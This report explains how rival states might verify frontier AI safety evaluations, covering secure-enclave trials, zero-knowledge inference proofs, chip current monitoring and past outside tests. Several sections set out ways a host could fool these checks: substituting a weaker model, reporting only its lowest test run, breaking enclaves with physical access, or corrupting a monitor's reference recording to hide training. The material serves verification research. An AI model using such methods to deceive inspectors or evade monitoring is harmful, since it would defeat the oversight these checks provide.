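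The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative takes a middle position in a separate article, which considers current enclaves usable on a limited scale for computations that are not very sensitive, but says the most sensitive ones need serious investment in data-centre security. Computations involving a frontier model's weights clearly belong in the most sensitive group. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, is more confident about cryptography, which he says can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. He is right about the mathematics, but his claim leaves open whether such a proof is computationally practical for a full evaluation of a frontier model.

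The reviews also differ over what states could do before the technology is ready. Baker and colleagues would begin with whistleblowers and interviews. Scher and Thiergart argue that states can often make up for missing technology by granting more access, such as letting foreign inspectors watch the host's researchers carry out an evaluation. Coe and Vaynman's theory gives a strong reason to doubt this, because a host that fears spying will refuse that kind of access. Scher and Thiergart avoid the problem by assuming strong political will at the start.

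They do not claim that secure testing would be enough, and they think it may be impossible to prove that testers have drawn out everything a very advanced model can do. MIRI's *Summary* of their review says that in 2026 AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. MIRI believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would probably kill everyone, so it has a strong interest in showing that states could verify a halt, which makes its caution about evaluations more persuasive.

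Agreement among the reviews is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because a small, overlapping group of researchers wrote them. Harack, Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann all worked on the study of research cooperation, and Siddiqui and Mindermann also helped write the November 2026 paper. Scher and Thiergart based part of their analysis on a forthcoming version of Baker's work. None of these researchers could determine from reading and interviews whether the chips already in data centres are secure enough for this purpose or whether states would have to replace them.

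## Trials of secure enclaves for AI evaluation

Since 2024, engineers have run at least three AI evaluations inside secure enclaves, which are protected parts of processors. The expert reviews could assess these enclaves only without running trials. The trials suggest that two organisations can test a model without seeing each other's secrets. But the partners were on good terms, and the models were much smaller than the most capable ones. Rival states would also have to consider who holds the machine and who made its chips.

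### How an enclave evaluation works

An enclave's guarantees all depend on a private key inside the chip, called the root of trust. The chip derives this key from unique secret numbers that the maker gives it during manufacture. The chip signs statements with the key, and the maker publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory.

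*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describe procedures with broadly the same steps.

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the enclave's software, and one of them starts it. The chip issues an attestation, a signed statement of the code it is running, and both parties check this before sending anything.
2. The developer encrypts the model weights so that only this enclave can read them, and loads them.
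3. The evaluator loads the encrypted test questions and the code that scores the answers.
4. The enclave runs the test. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the chip then signs another attestation, which ties the result to cryptographic fingerprints of the weights, the questions and the scoring code.
5. The agreed result leaves the enclave, which shuts down and erases its contents.

The attestation also contains fingerprints of the enclave's software, which are useful only if the parties know which software produces them. Ideally, the source code is public, so anyone can rebuild the software exactly and check that the fingerprint matches. If the software had been substituted, a single honest outsider could expose it by rebuilding the public code and getting a different fingerprint. The chip's lowest layers of software are an exception, because Intel and AMD keep that code closed and users have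 to trust them.

Ideally, both parties would read all the other code, but a developer may want to hide the code that runs its model, and an evaluator may want to hide its scoring method. Trask and colleagues suggest letting each party black out parts of its code. Software would then confirm that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

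Suppose a state with the threshold of twenty cyberattack tasks runs its test this way and its model scores nineteen. If the enclave is sound, the inspector can be confident that the host ran the agreed test and reported the score accurately. The inspector also has a fingerprint of the weights that produced the score. But the host could have loaded a weaker model than its best, and the fingerprint would not show this.

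Schnabl and colleagues propose that customers also reach the model through an enclave, to show that the model in use is the one that was tested. The enclave would reject weights that did not match the audited ones and would sign each answer. Every machine serving the model would then need an enclave. The host could still keep an undeclared model elsewhere, and the hundred tasks might miss the danger.

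### From public stand-ins to real secrets

| Trial | Model and hardware | Test | Time or cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, 2024 | GPT-2 on one Nvidia H100 chip with an AMD enclave, in Microsoft's cloud | Five rows of a public biology dataset | 28 minutes 3 seconds, including 1 minute 11 seconds of data transfer and computing | The procedure worked |
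| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | A compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on general-purpose processors, in Amazon's cloud | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | About 100 times slower than on a graphics chip | 51.4 per cent on a general knowledge test, against 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip |
| Google DeepMind with two outside evaluators, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one Nvidia H100 chip with an Intel enclave, in Google's cloud | Two private sets of prompts about harmful content | Not measured; an Nvidia estimate puts the slowdown below 5 per cent | The procedure worked; no published scores |

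The 2024 pilot was mainly a rehearsal. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, explains that OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for this purpose, ran it to see whether two organisations could agree on a computation. GPT-2, an old open-weight model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and the biology dataset stood in for the British institute's secret questions. The participants spent almost 27 of the 28 minutes preparing and approving the computation, although they were all on the same call. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says the pilot did not meet the main goal because neither organisation had real secrets at stake.

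Schnabl and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, measured speed more closely. Amazon's enclaves could not use graphics chips, which run AI models much faster than general-purpose processors. The model produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about nine minutes, compared with five seconds on a graphics chip. The model ran only about 10 per cent faster on the same number of processor cores without an enclave, so the enclave itself caused little of the delay.

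In *Attestable Audits*, processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 on a general-purpose processor with an enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a graphics chip. The paper reports a ratio of 21.7, but according to its own prices, that figure applies to general-purpose processors without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect that using graphics chips with enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times.

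Fitting the model into the enclave's memory also required compressing it, which probably explains part of its lower score. In a test for dangerous abilities, a lower score favours the host because it makes the model look safer. An attestation can prove that the compressed copy came from the declared model, but not that it is equally capable.

The 2026 trial was the first in which both sides protected real secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced it for Google DeepMind on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The evaluators were the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American non-profit, and Singapore's AI safety institute. AVERI used prompts that no model had processed, taken from AILuminate, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent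 crime. The Singaporean institute used its own prompts about harmful content in the local context.

Singapore's government institute was therefore able to test Google's private model without showing Google its questions. This is the closest published precedent for an enclave evaluation between states, although Singapore is not a rival of the United States and the machine was in Google's cloud.

The model's answers left the enclave, and AVERI's staff decrypted and graded them. Between rival states, those answers would be sensitive because an inspector who read many of them would learn in detail what the model could do. Schnabl and colleagues also acknowledge that someone might extract parts of a model through its answers. Two states would have to agree on an automatic grader inside the enclave or strictly limit what the inspector could read.

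The evaluators also had to trust Google more than the ideal design requires. Google's engineers could not remove all the company's proprietary code in the time available, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect. Outsiders could read the source code of the enclave's operating system but could not rebuild Google's exact version. Google's service also signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues disclose these compromises and plan to improve on them. The compromises are reasonable between partners, but a rival's inspector would have to rely on the host for some of the facts that the enclave was supposed to prove.

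The US government is also exploring the method. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has signed a research agreement to use OpenMined's software, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*. The centre's parent agency, NIST, expects the work to inform voluntary standards. None of the three trials had a Chinese partner.

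### Scaling up to frontier models

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that enclave evaluations had worked on a small language model but would have to become much more efficient to be viable for frontier models. The Gemini trial was only partial progress toward this. Google calls Flash Lite "frontier class", but it is a lightweight model from 2025 that ran on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

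The largest models are far bigger. In May 2026, the research organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted a workshop on verifying AI development, attended by more than 100 researchers and engineers. Its report, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), reports that the most powerful models' weights take up several terabytes and that current enclaves are typically unsuitable for running them at scale. Just holding two terabytes of weights would take at least 25 chips like the one in the Gemini trial.

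Using many chips also creates new security problems, because the chips constantly exchange data and all of it needs protection. After the 2024 pilot, Trask and colleagues warned that even the timing of this traffic could reveal information about a model. Nvidia advertises newer chips that can encrypt data across large clusters with little loss of speed, but none of the three trials tested this. Nvidia's estimate of a slowdown below 5 per cent is for the older H100, so it is weak evidence about the slowdown when evaluating a model spread over dozens of chips.

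The trials were also narrow because they only gave the models inputs and collected outputs. They did not include the tests of a model's internal signals that *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) recommends. An enclave could in principle run such a test and release only a conclusion, but the developer would have to make sure that the conclusion did not reveal parts of the weights.

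Even a simple test takes a lot of work to approve. Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review, not computing, the main bottleneck in the Gemini trial. Rival governments would presumably review the code more slowly than business partners, and might have to repeat some of the work whenever the model's software changed.

### Testing against an independent attacker

None of the three trials reported an independent attempt to break the system. The start-up Lucid Computing has set up a testbed for such attempts, using two servers with 16 H100 chips at a government-funded research institute. The company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes equipment meant to verify where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded. Enclave attestation supports the claim about the model, and other sensors and devices cross-check the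 chips' location and activity.

Lucid builds and repairs the system, while the institute's red team, specialists who attack it to find weaknesses, chooses the tests without showing Lucid the plan. The project is due to last 18 months, and both sides have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a 2026 article by Amodo, an engineering firm in the same field, describes the testbed as already running. Neither company's account reports any results.

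This arrangement should produce better evidence than a demonstration by the builder alone. Even a good result would have limits, because the testbed checks which model is present but does not run a safety evaluation. Lucid Computing also says the testbed is not "treaty-grade", nobody has worked out how to scale it to 100,000 chips, and it cannot cover undeclared computers.

### When the host has the machine

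Cloud companies offer enclaves mainly to reassure customers that the company's staff and software cannot read their data. A state under inspection is a much more dangerous adversary because it may have the machine in its own building, expert engineers, and plenty of time. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that Nvidia did not intend the enclave features of its H100 generation to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

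SecurityWeek reported that in 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines broke current Intel and AMD enclaves, along with the Nvidia attestation that relies on them. Intel (2025) and AMD (2025) replied that their protections do not cover such attacks, and AMD said it planned no fix.

That position is defensible for a bank renting space in a guarded data centre, but it is a serious problem for an arms control inspector, because a host that broke its own enclave could read the inspector's questions. If the host obtained the signing key, it could also produce an attestation for a test that never took place, and the signature would look valid to the inspector. The *AViD Workshop 2026* report therefore considers attestations from inside an adversary's data centre probably insufficient on their own against a state.

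The proposed remedies are to enclose the machines, watch them with cameras and sensors, and make any tampering visible. An inspector could also send each chip a cryptographic challenge every few seconds, so the host could not remove a chip for long without missing a challenge. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that this fails if the host has already copied the chip's key, and that AI chips break down often enough that a missed challenge does not prove tampering.

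Moving the machine to the inspector's country would let the inspector trust the result more, but the host would have to send its weights to a building that its rival controlled.

### Whose keys to trust

An enclave still requires trust. According to Trask and colleagues, its guarantee holds unless the company that runs the computer colludes with the company that made the chip. Two businesses using an enclave can often accept that risk, because neither company has much reason to help cheat a customer. In a dispute between states, both companies may answer to the same government.

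In the Gemini trial, this trust was concentrated in three American companies. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the attestation, while Intel and Nvidia made the chips. A Chinese inspector in AVERI's place would have had to believe that the US government had not secretly obtained keys or help from any of them.

If China hosted the evaluation on Chinese chips, American inspectors would have to trust keys from a Chinese manufacturer. If export controls allowed China to use American chips, the inspectors could trust the keys more, but China would still have physical control of the machines. China might also fear that the American chips had a hidden function that could expose its weights.

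Neither side can check an advanced AI chip part by part, as it could with the 500-part warhead device. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative knows of no way to image the chip's tens of billions of transistors without destroying it. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so taking one apart does not show that the next is safe. If one chip in a thousand were rigged and inspectors destroyed fifty at random, they would have a 5 per cent chance of picking the rigged one, and they would still have to recognise what was wrong with it. Sampling would work better if the host had to rig many chips to cheat.

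### Ways to avoid relying on one side's chips

Rival states could watch each other's chips being made, or make them together. For advanced chips, this would expose some of the most valuable industrial secrets of designers such as Nvidia and manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative treats joint production as an open problem. Older, simpler chips are easier to make jointly or inspect, and could go into separate devices that record fingerprints of the data passing between AI chips. These devices would give inspectors a second root of trust, independent of the AI chip's maker, but nobody yet knows how difficult or expensive they would be to install at scale. Speakers at the May workshop also discussed open chip designs that outsiders could check for flaws, though publishing a design does not prove that a factory followed it.

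A neutral data centre would address physical access more directly. The two states would build and guard it together, preferably in a third country, and nothing would enter or leave without the consent of both. They could keep it disconnected from outside networks, which would make it hard for even a rigged chip to leak the weights, though the chip might still falsify a score. Each state might also insist on the right to wipe the computers' memory if it feared a raid.

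In July 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thought that construction of a jointly guarded centre could begin immediately, but it also identified security problems with no publicly known robust solution. It considers the centre's feasibility a major uncertainty for AI verification as a whole. The host would also have to let its weights leave the country, which it may refuse to do however well both sides guard the building.

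The two sides could also repeat the evaluation on enclaves from different makers, so that each side could rely on the attestation it trusted. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes the result more credible but also makes a leak more likely, because breaking any one enclave exposes the secrets. If a rival has an independent 10 per cent chance of breaking each of two enclaves, it has a 1 per cent chance of being able to fake both results and a 19 per cent chance of being able to read the secrets in at least one.

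If one enclave were American and the other Chinese, each government would have a signature from a manufacturer in its own country, but each would also have to load its most valuable model onto a chip that its rival had made. Schnabl and colleagues designed their method to work on several makers' enclaves but have tried it only on Amazon's.

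## Trials of cryptographic proofs and outside measurement

An inspector who relies on a secure enclave has to trust keys that a chipmaker created, possibly in the host's own country. Researchers are testing two approaches that avoid those keys. In one, the host supplies a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer, and the inspector checks the proof on their own computer. This can protect the weights but covers only the work that the host submits. In the other, the inspector measures the host's chips from outside, for example by recording the electric current they draw. These measurements can expose undeclared work but do not identify the model that is running.

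### From a fingerprint to a proof

A commitment is a fingerprint that binds the developer to one set of weights. The developer computes it with a hash function, a formula whose output changes unpredictably if any of the input changes. In practice, nobody can find a second set of weights with the same fingerprint. But a published fingerprint does not show which model is answering questions.

To connect the two, the developer can give a zero-knowledge proof that a reply came from the committed weights. The procedure has five steps.

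1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. It runs the model on a prompt and returns the reply.
3. It repeats the calculation and records each operation, such as multiplying matrices and rounding the results.
4. A program called a prover turns this record into a proof that the operations used the committed weights, followed the model's rules and led to this reply.
5. The inspector runs a checking program on the commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof. This takes neither the weights nor a powerful computer.

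A large model performs billions of operations for every token, but the checking program avoids repeating them by testing random combinations of the results. Suppose the developer says that two n-by-n matrices, A and B, multiply to give C. Computing AB the usual way takes n³ multiplications. The inspector can instead pick a random column of n numbers, r, and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes only 3n² multiplications. If both sides do their arithmetic modulo a prime p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p.

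In this simple version the inspector sees the matrices. A zero-knowledge system applies similar random tests to numbers that the developer has committed to and masked, so the inspector learns only whether the equations hold. The masks serve the same purpose as the unknown number of marbles in the warhead scheme.

Early cryptographic proof systems worked only for small models. In 2024, researchers demonstrated the whole process for safety and performance tests, proving that a model had reached a given score on a dataset while keeping its weights secret. Proofs for larger models took much longer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that proving one pass through a model with 13 billion weights takes close to 15 minutes.

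### What FlashProve proves

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype it had promised earlier, which works on a model about thirty times that size. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) lists contributors from the company, the universities EPFL and MIT, and the cryptography firm StarkWare. According to the *AViD Workshop 2026* report, developers have their own reason to want such a tool, because it could reveal whether an insider or intruder had tampered with a model in use. Warhead inspection equipment never had this kind of commercial market.

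The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is divided into many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only about 17 billion parameters for each token. FlashProve saves work by proving only the calculations the model performed. It also proves that the model selected the right experts, without revealing which ones.

The main figures below come from the technical report, as summarised in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) and, in more detail, in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi.

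| Part of the process | Published result |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Making 24 proofs together on one Nvidia H100 chip | About 223 seconds, or 110 tokens a second |
| GPU time compared with ordinary running | 70 to 95 times as much |
| Size of each proof | About 19 megabytes |
| Checking a proof without a GPU | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 on one |
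| Longest prompt and reply combined | 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words |

The speed of 110 tokens a second includes tokens in the prompt. In the main test, each proof covered a window of 1,024 tokens but confirmed only one token of output, the one directly after the prompt, so the chip confirmed one new token about every nine seconds. One token is enough for a multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer. The team also made proofs that checked every token of a reply, and these took no measurably longer. Counting only those reply tokens, Sun reports a speed of 39.1 a second.

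For the comparison with ordinary running, Anthropic ran Maverick on eight H100s with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and measured how long it took to process the prompts. Writing a reply is a separate, slower stage, because the model produces one token at a time. The ratio of 70 to 95 therefore can't be used to estimate the extra time needed for a long written answer.

FlashProve is still a large advance. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that only one earlier system had produced proofs for this model, taking 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. That proof filled 93.6 gigabytes and took another 17.7 hours to check. The earlier team used a much less powerful machine, a single Nvidia DGX Spark, so some of the improvement comes from the hardware.

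### The cost of proving an evaluation

Suppose an inspector has 1,000 test prompts, each filling the 1,024-token window. At 110 tokens a second, one H100 would need about 2.6 hours to make the proofs, compared with about two minutes to process the prompts without proofs. The proofs would take up about 19 gigabytes, and the inspector could check them one after another in less than five hours. Two governments could therefore easily prove a whole evaluation made up of short questions.

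Proving everything a model does in public use would be far more expensive. If the ratio held for all the model's traffic, a company would need 70 to 95 chips generating proofs for every chip serving customers.

Long agent tasks are harder to prove because a model that tries to break into a simulated network may read and write hundreds of thousands of tokens, far beyond FlashProve's window. The host cannot simply divide the task into short pieces, because each new token depends on what came before. Other developers have reported longer windows. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes early results from the start-up Attestable, whose system has a window of 16,000 tokens. *Sable* (2026) reports a proof of about 4,000 tokens in 92 seconds, but the system has no zero-knowledge mode yet, so it could not protect secret weights.

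A longer window would not be enough for agent tasks. The model's tools and the simulated network run outside the model, and their responses become part of its next prompt. A proof can show how the model reacted to a message that a password had failed, but not that the password really failed. The inspector would need other evidence that the host had run the simulation honestly.

Evaluators may also want to train a model further to draw out its abilities. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* puts the time to prove one step of such training at two to four minutes, even with an efficient training method and a model of only 3 to 13 billion parameters. Proving a thousand steps would take 33 to 67 hours, about a thousand times as long as the training itself.

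### What a proof leaves open

FlashProve's proofs apply to a modified version of the model. The team took a public copy of Maverick with weights compressed to four bits each and converted it to whole-number arithmetic, which is easier to prove. Commercial services use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. Song (2026) argues in *FlashProve-Next* that the two versions' outputs diverge on long texts and when two possible tokens have almost equal scores. An honest developer might then be unable to prove a reply that its service really gave, and each failure could leak a little about the model's internal numbers. The mismatch is real, although Song has designed a competing system and so has an interest in making this criticism.

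The host could avoid failed proofs by using the whole-number version of the model to answer the evaluation questions. The inspector would then need evidence that this version was as capable as the deployed one, as with the compressed Llama model in the Cambridge enclave trial.

FlashProve also restricts how the model chooses tokens. It confirms that an output token was the one the model scored highest, whereas commercial services usually pick at random among the likely tokens. Evaluators use that randomness when they allow several attempts at a task. A model that always picks the top token gives the same answer to the same prompt, so repeated attempts would reveal nothing more.

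The host would also be concerned that FlashProve does not hide the model's architecture, which most frontier developers keep secret, and that no developer has yet risked its own secrets in a published trial. The team tested the system on weights that anyone can download.

FlashProve protects only the host's secrets, whereas enclaves are meant to protect the inspector's as well. The host runs the model on the inspector's prompts, so it sees them. If it committed to its weights before the prompts arrived, it could not retrain that model to fail them, but it could use them to prepare for the next test. It would also learn anything the prompts revealed about subjects such as biological weapons.

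With FlashProve, the two sides do not have to trust the same machine, which is a clear advantage over both enclaves and warhead inspection equipment. The inspector can write or examine its own checking program and run it at home, and the host can do the same with the prover. Each side therefore controls the software that matters most to it, since a faulty checking program might accept a false proof and a faulty prover might leak weights.

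That software needs more scrutiny. Anthropic's model Claude helped write it, and the team used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol is sound and reveals nothing extra. One of the two checking programs is also written in Lean. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, and nobody has formally verified the prover. The cryptographic proofs depend on hash functions, which, according to Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026), should also make them resistant to quantum computers.

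Even flawless software would only show which model answered. If a model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, a valid proof confirms that the committed weights produced the refusal, but the same weights might give a full explanation if the prompt were worded differently. Anthropic suggests that a developer could prove that a model had spent at least a million tokens looking for a flaw in some code and found none. An inspector could then be sure that the search took place, but not that it was competent or that the code was safe.

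As with an enclave, the host could submit a weak model and hide a stronger one. Proofs of its replies to customers would show that the replies came from the tested model, but the host would never have to provide proofs for a model it used only in secret. Anthropic suggests that regulators could ask companies to prove that their chips had been answering requests instead of training stronger models, but 孙 notes that such proofs cannot rule out training elsewhere at the same time.

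### Checking only a sample

Several cheaper methods check part of the work. The table compares the main options with a full proof.

| Method | What it can confirm | Who handles the weights | Undeclared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | A reply came from the committed weights | Only the host | Not covered |
| Repeating a sample of the declared work | The host's records are accurate | The host and whoever repeats the work | Not covered |
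| Measuring the chips' electric current | The chips are doing only permitted kinds of work | Only the host | Covered on chips that the inspector can measure |

The simplest option is to rerun some of the declared work and compare the results. In the example of the two states with a limit of twenty cyberattack tasks, if a model completed thirty-five of the hundred tasks and the host declared nineteen, the host must have misreported at least sixteen. An inspector who could repeat ten randomly chosen tasks exactly would have an 84 per cent chance of picking at least one of the sixteen. With twenty tasks, the chance would be 98 per cent.

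Repeating a model's computation exactly is hard because tiny differences in rounding can change its answer. Researchers have nevertheless used software on an ordinary processor to reproduce the outputs of several generations of Nvidia chips bit for bit. They need the weights, the software versions, the type of chip, how the work was split between chips and how many requests the chips handled together. A host can record all of this with little overhead.

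Recomputation poses a problem for rival states because whoever repeats the work must have the weights. Song notes that existing methods of this kind also require the full prompt and the random numbers behind the model's choices. Recomputation requires few resources but does not by itself protect the model. The two sides would have to do it somewhere like an enclave or a jointly guarded data centre, and would take on the problems of that setting.

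Some researchers are trying to combine sampling with cryptography. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tests a method on Llama 2 7B, for which an earlier zero-knowledge system took 388 seconds to prove one run. In the new method, the developer commits to a record of the calculation, which took 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals a few randomly chosen parts, including some of the model's weights. That may not matter much for a customer checking an open model, but a state would reveal some of its model's weights to its rival with every proof.

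Song's system is meant to keep the weights hidden while checking a random sample of the calculation in the model's normal arithmetic. If at least a fraction σ of the work is wrong and the system checks k random parts, it catches the fault with a probability of

1 − (1 − σ)^k

If half the work were wrong, ten checks would all miss the errors about once in a thousand attempts. A dishonest developer could prepare proofs in private until one happened to pass, so Song requires 105 checks in each of three categories. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, the developer's chance of success would be below one in a trillion.

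The choice of σ matters more for governments than for ordinary customers. Song sets it at one half by default, because a company that secretly uses a cheaper model usually changes most of the calculation. The system offers no guarantee below that level, so up to half of the tokens in a reply could be false. A state hiding a dangerous ability might need to change only a few words. Lowering σ to one tenth would require 2,073 checks instead of 315, and each proof would take six to seven times as much computation.

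The prototype is also at an early stage. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, and Song has not yet finished the mathematical argument that the fastest version hides everything it should.

### Measuring chips from outside

All these methods start from work the host has declared. To look for undeclared work, an inspector needs a signal that a chip gives off regardless of what its owner reports. Electric current is a good candidate because a chip's power use varies with the calculations it performs, and training produces a different pattern from answering requests.

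Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on a graphics chip. Kimpson used a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that fits around a power cable and measures the current without touching the conductor, to record 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, training a model or running one. Kimpson treated training as prohibited and the other two activities as permitted.

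A computer program then learned the patterns of permitted work and flagged short windows of the recording that did not fit them. It learned without examples of training, so an inspector would not have to anticipate every way of cheating. The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained training, including those in which Kimpson disguised it with one of five strategies. When training alternated with declared work, a continuous monitor caught all 188 episodes of training, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

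These are strong results for a first test on a single chip, but one false alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate. If the observed rate held, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine readings or wait for repeated alarms before accusing anyone. Kimpson also chose the five disguises in advance, whereas a state could study the monitor and keep adjusting its methods.

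The method's main weakness is the reference recording. When Kimpson left idle periods out of it, the monitor raised an alarm during almost all idle time, which made the mistake obvious. But if the operator trained a model during the reference recording, the monitor could treat training as normal. It could then miss hidden training, with no false alarms on permitted work to reveal the problem. A fake template would undermine a warhead inspection in the same way. An inspector would therefore need independent evidence of what the chip was doing during the reference recording, perhaps from repeating the declared work.

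Current readings would help more with a ban on training than with a safety evaluation. They might reveal that a host was training an undeclared model, but a host that already had one could run it on chips permitted for running models. The readings also don't show whether the host used the agreed questions or reported the right score. The weights stay with the host, but a cautious government would want to know what else a rival could learn from months of detailed recordings.

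The inspector also has to find the chips and attach a sensor to each one it wants to cover. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David in Somerville, 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. It argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would let the data centres reopen.

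## How outside evaluators have tested frontier models so far

Enclaves, cryptographic proofs and current sensors are still experimental, so outside evaluators have mostly tested frontier models by ordinary means such as contracts, online interfaces and interviews with staff. There is no public record of a government testing a rival state's closed frontier model with the developer's cooperation. The nearest cases involve allied governments, competing companies and independent organisations, or models whose weights anyone can download.

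### Tests by friendly governments

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST), do much of the outside testing of frontier models. In late 2024, under earlier names, they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The companies took part voluntarily and kept the weights on their own servers.

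AISI has since tested a series of closed American models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps the institute had seen on long attack tasks. Outsiders can read the results but can't repeat the tests without the private tasks and the same access to the models.

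A government can more easily demand evidence from its own companies than from foreign ones. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes how California's frontier AI law lets companies design their own safety practices but gives government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. These state frameworks give China no right to inspect, but the US government would need comparable national powers before it could promise that a private American developer would admit inspectors.

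### When two teams run the same test

An international network of government institutes has run joint exercises since 2024 to see whether teams in different countries get the same results. China was not among the network's ten founding members. The first exercise used Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, and the teams found that small differences in method could change the scores. The network has since published a list of key practices and open questions, according to NIST.

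Even with identical methods, chance alone can produce different verdicts near a threshold. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of completing each of the hundred cyberattack tasks in the invented agreement. It would complete 20 on average, but most runs would score between 12 and 28, and about 46 per cent would fall below the limit of 20. An honest host and an honest inspector using the same test could easily disagree about whether this model complies.

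A dishonest host could exploit the same scatter by running the test five times in private and declaring only the lowest score, which would fall under the limit about 95 per cent of the time. An enclave or a cryptographic proof could confirm that the declared run took place, but the inspector would also need to know how many other runs the host had made.

### Competitors testing each other

Competing companies are a closer analogy to rival states than allied institutes are, because each company has something to lose if the other learns too much. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August.

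In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a legally binding arrangement to stress-test each other's AI, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. Each company would have used the other's commercial models through an ordinary API, according to the terms relayed by 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. The proposed deal excluded unreleased models, and both companies promised not to keep the other's data from the tests. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reports that the deal collapsed after reaching the contract stage, and sees this as a trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape.

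One failed contract is too little evidence for so broad a conclusion, especially since the same companies had managed a less formal exchange a year earlier. Still, the contract would not have required either company to hand over weights or give access to an unreleased model, and American courts could have enforced it. Two states would be asking for more access, and no higher court could enforce their agreement.

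### Testing a rival's open models

American evaluators have tested several Chinese models without anyone's permission, because the developers had published the weights. CAISI began with DeepSeek's models in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that they lagged American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI tested it that month, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to dig.watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

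The British and American institutes then jointly assessed Moonshot's next major model in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of the tests measures whether a model can build a complete attack from a known software vulnerability. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, compared with an average of 76.2 per cent for top American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The gap to older American models closed within months. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, performed about as well on three new cyber ranges as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June.

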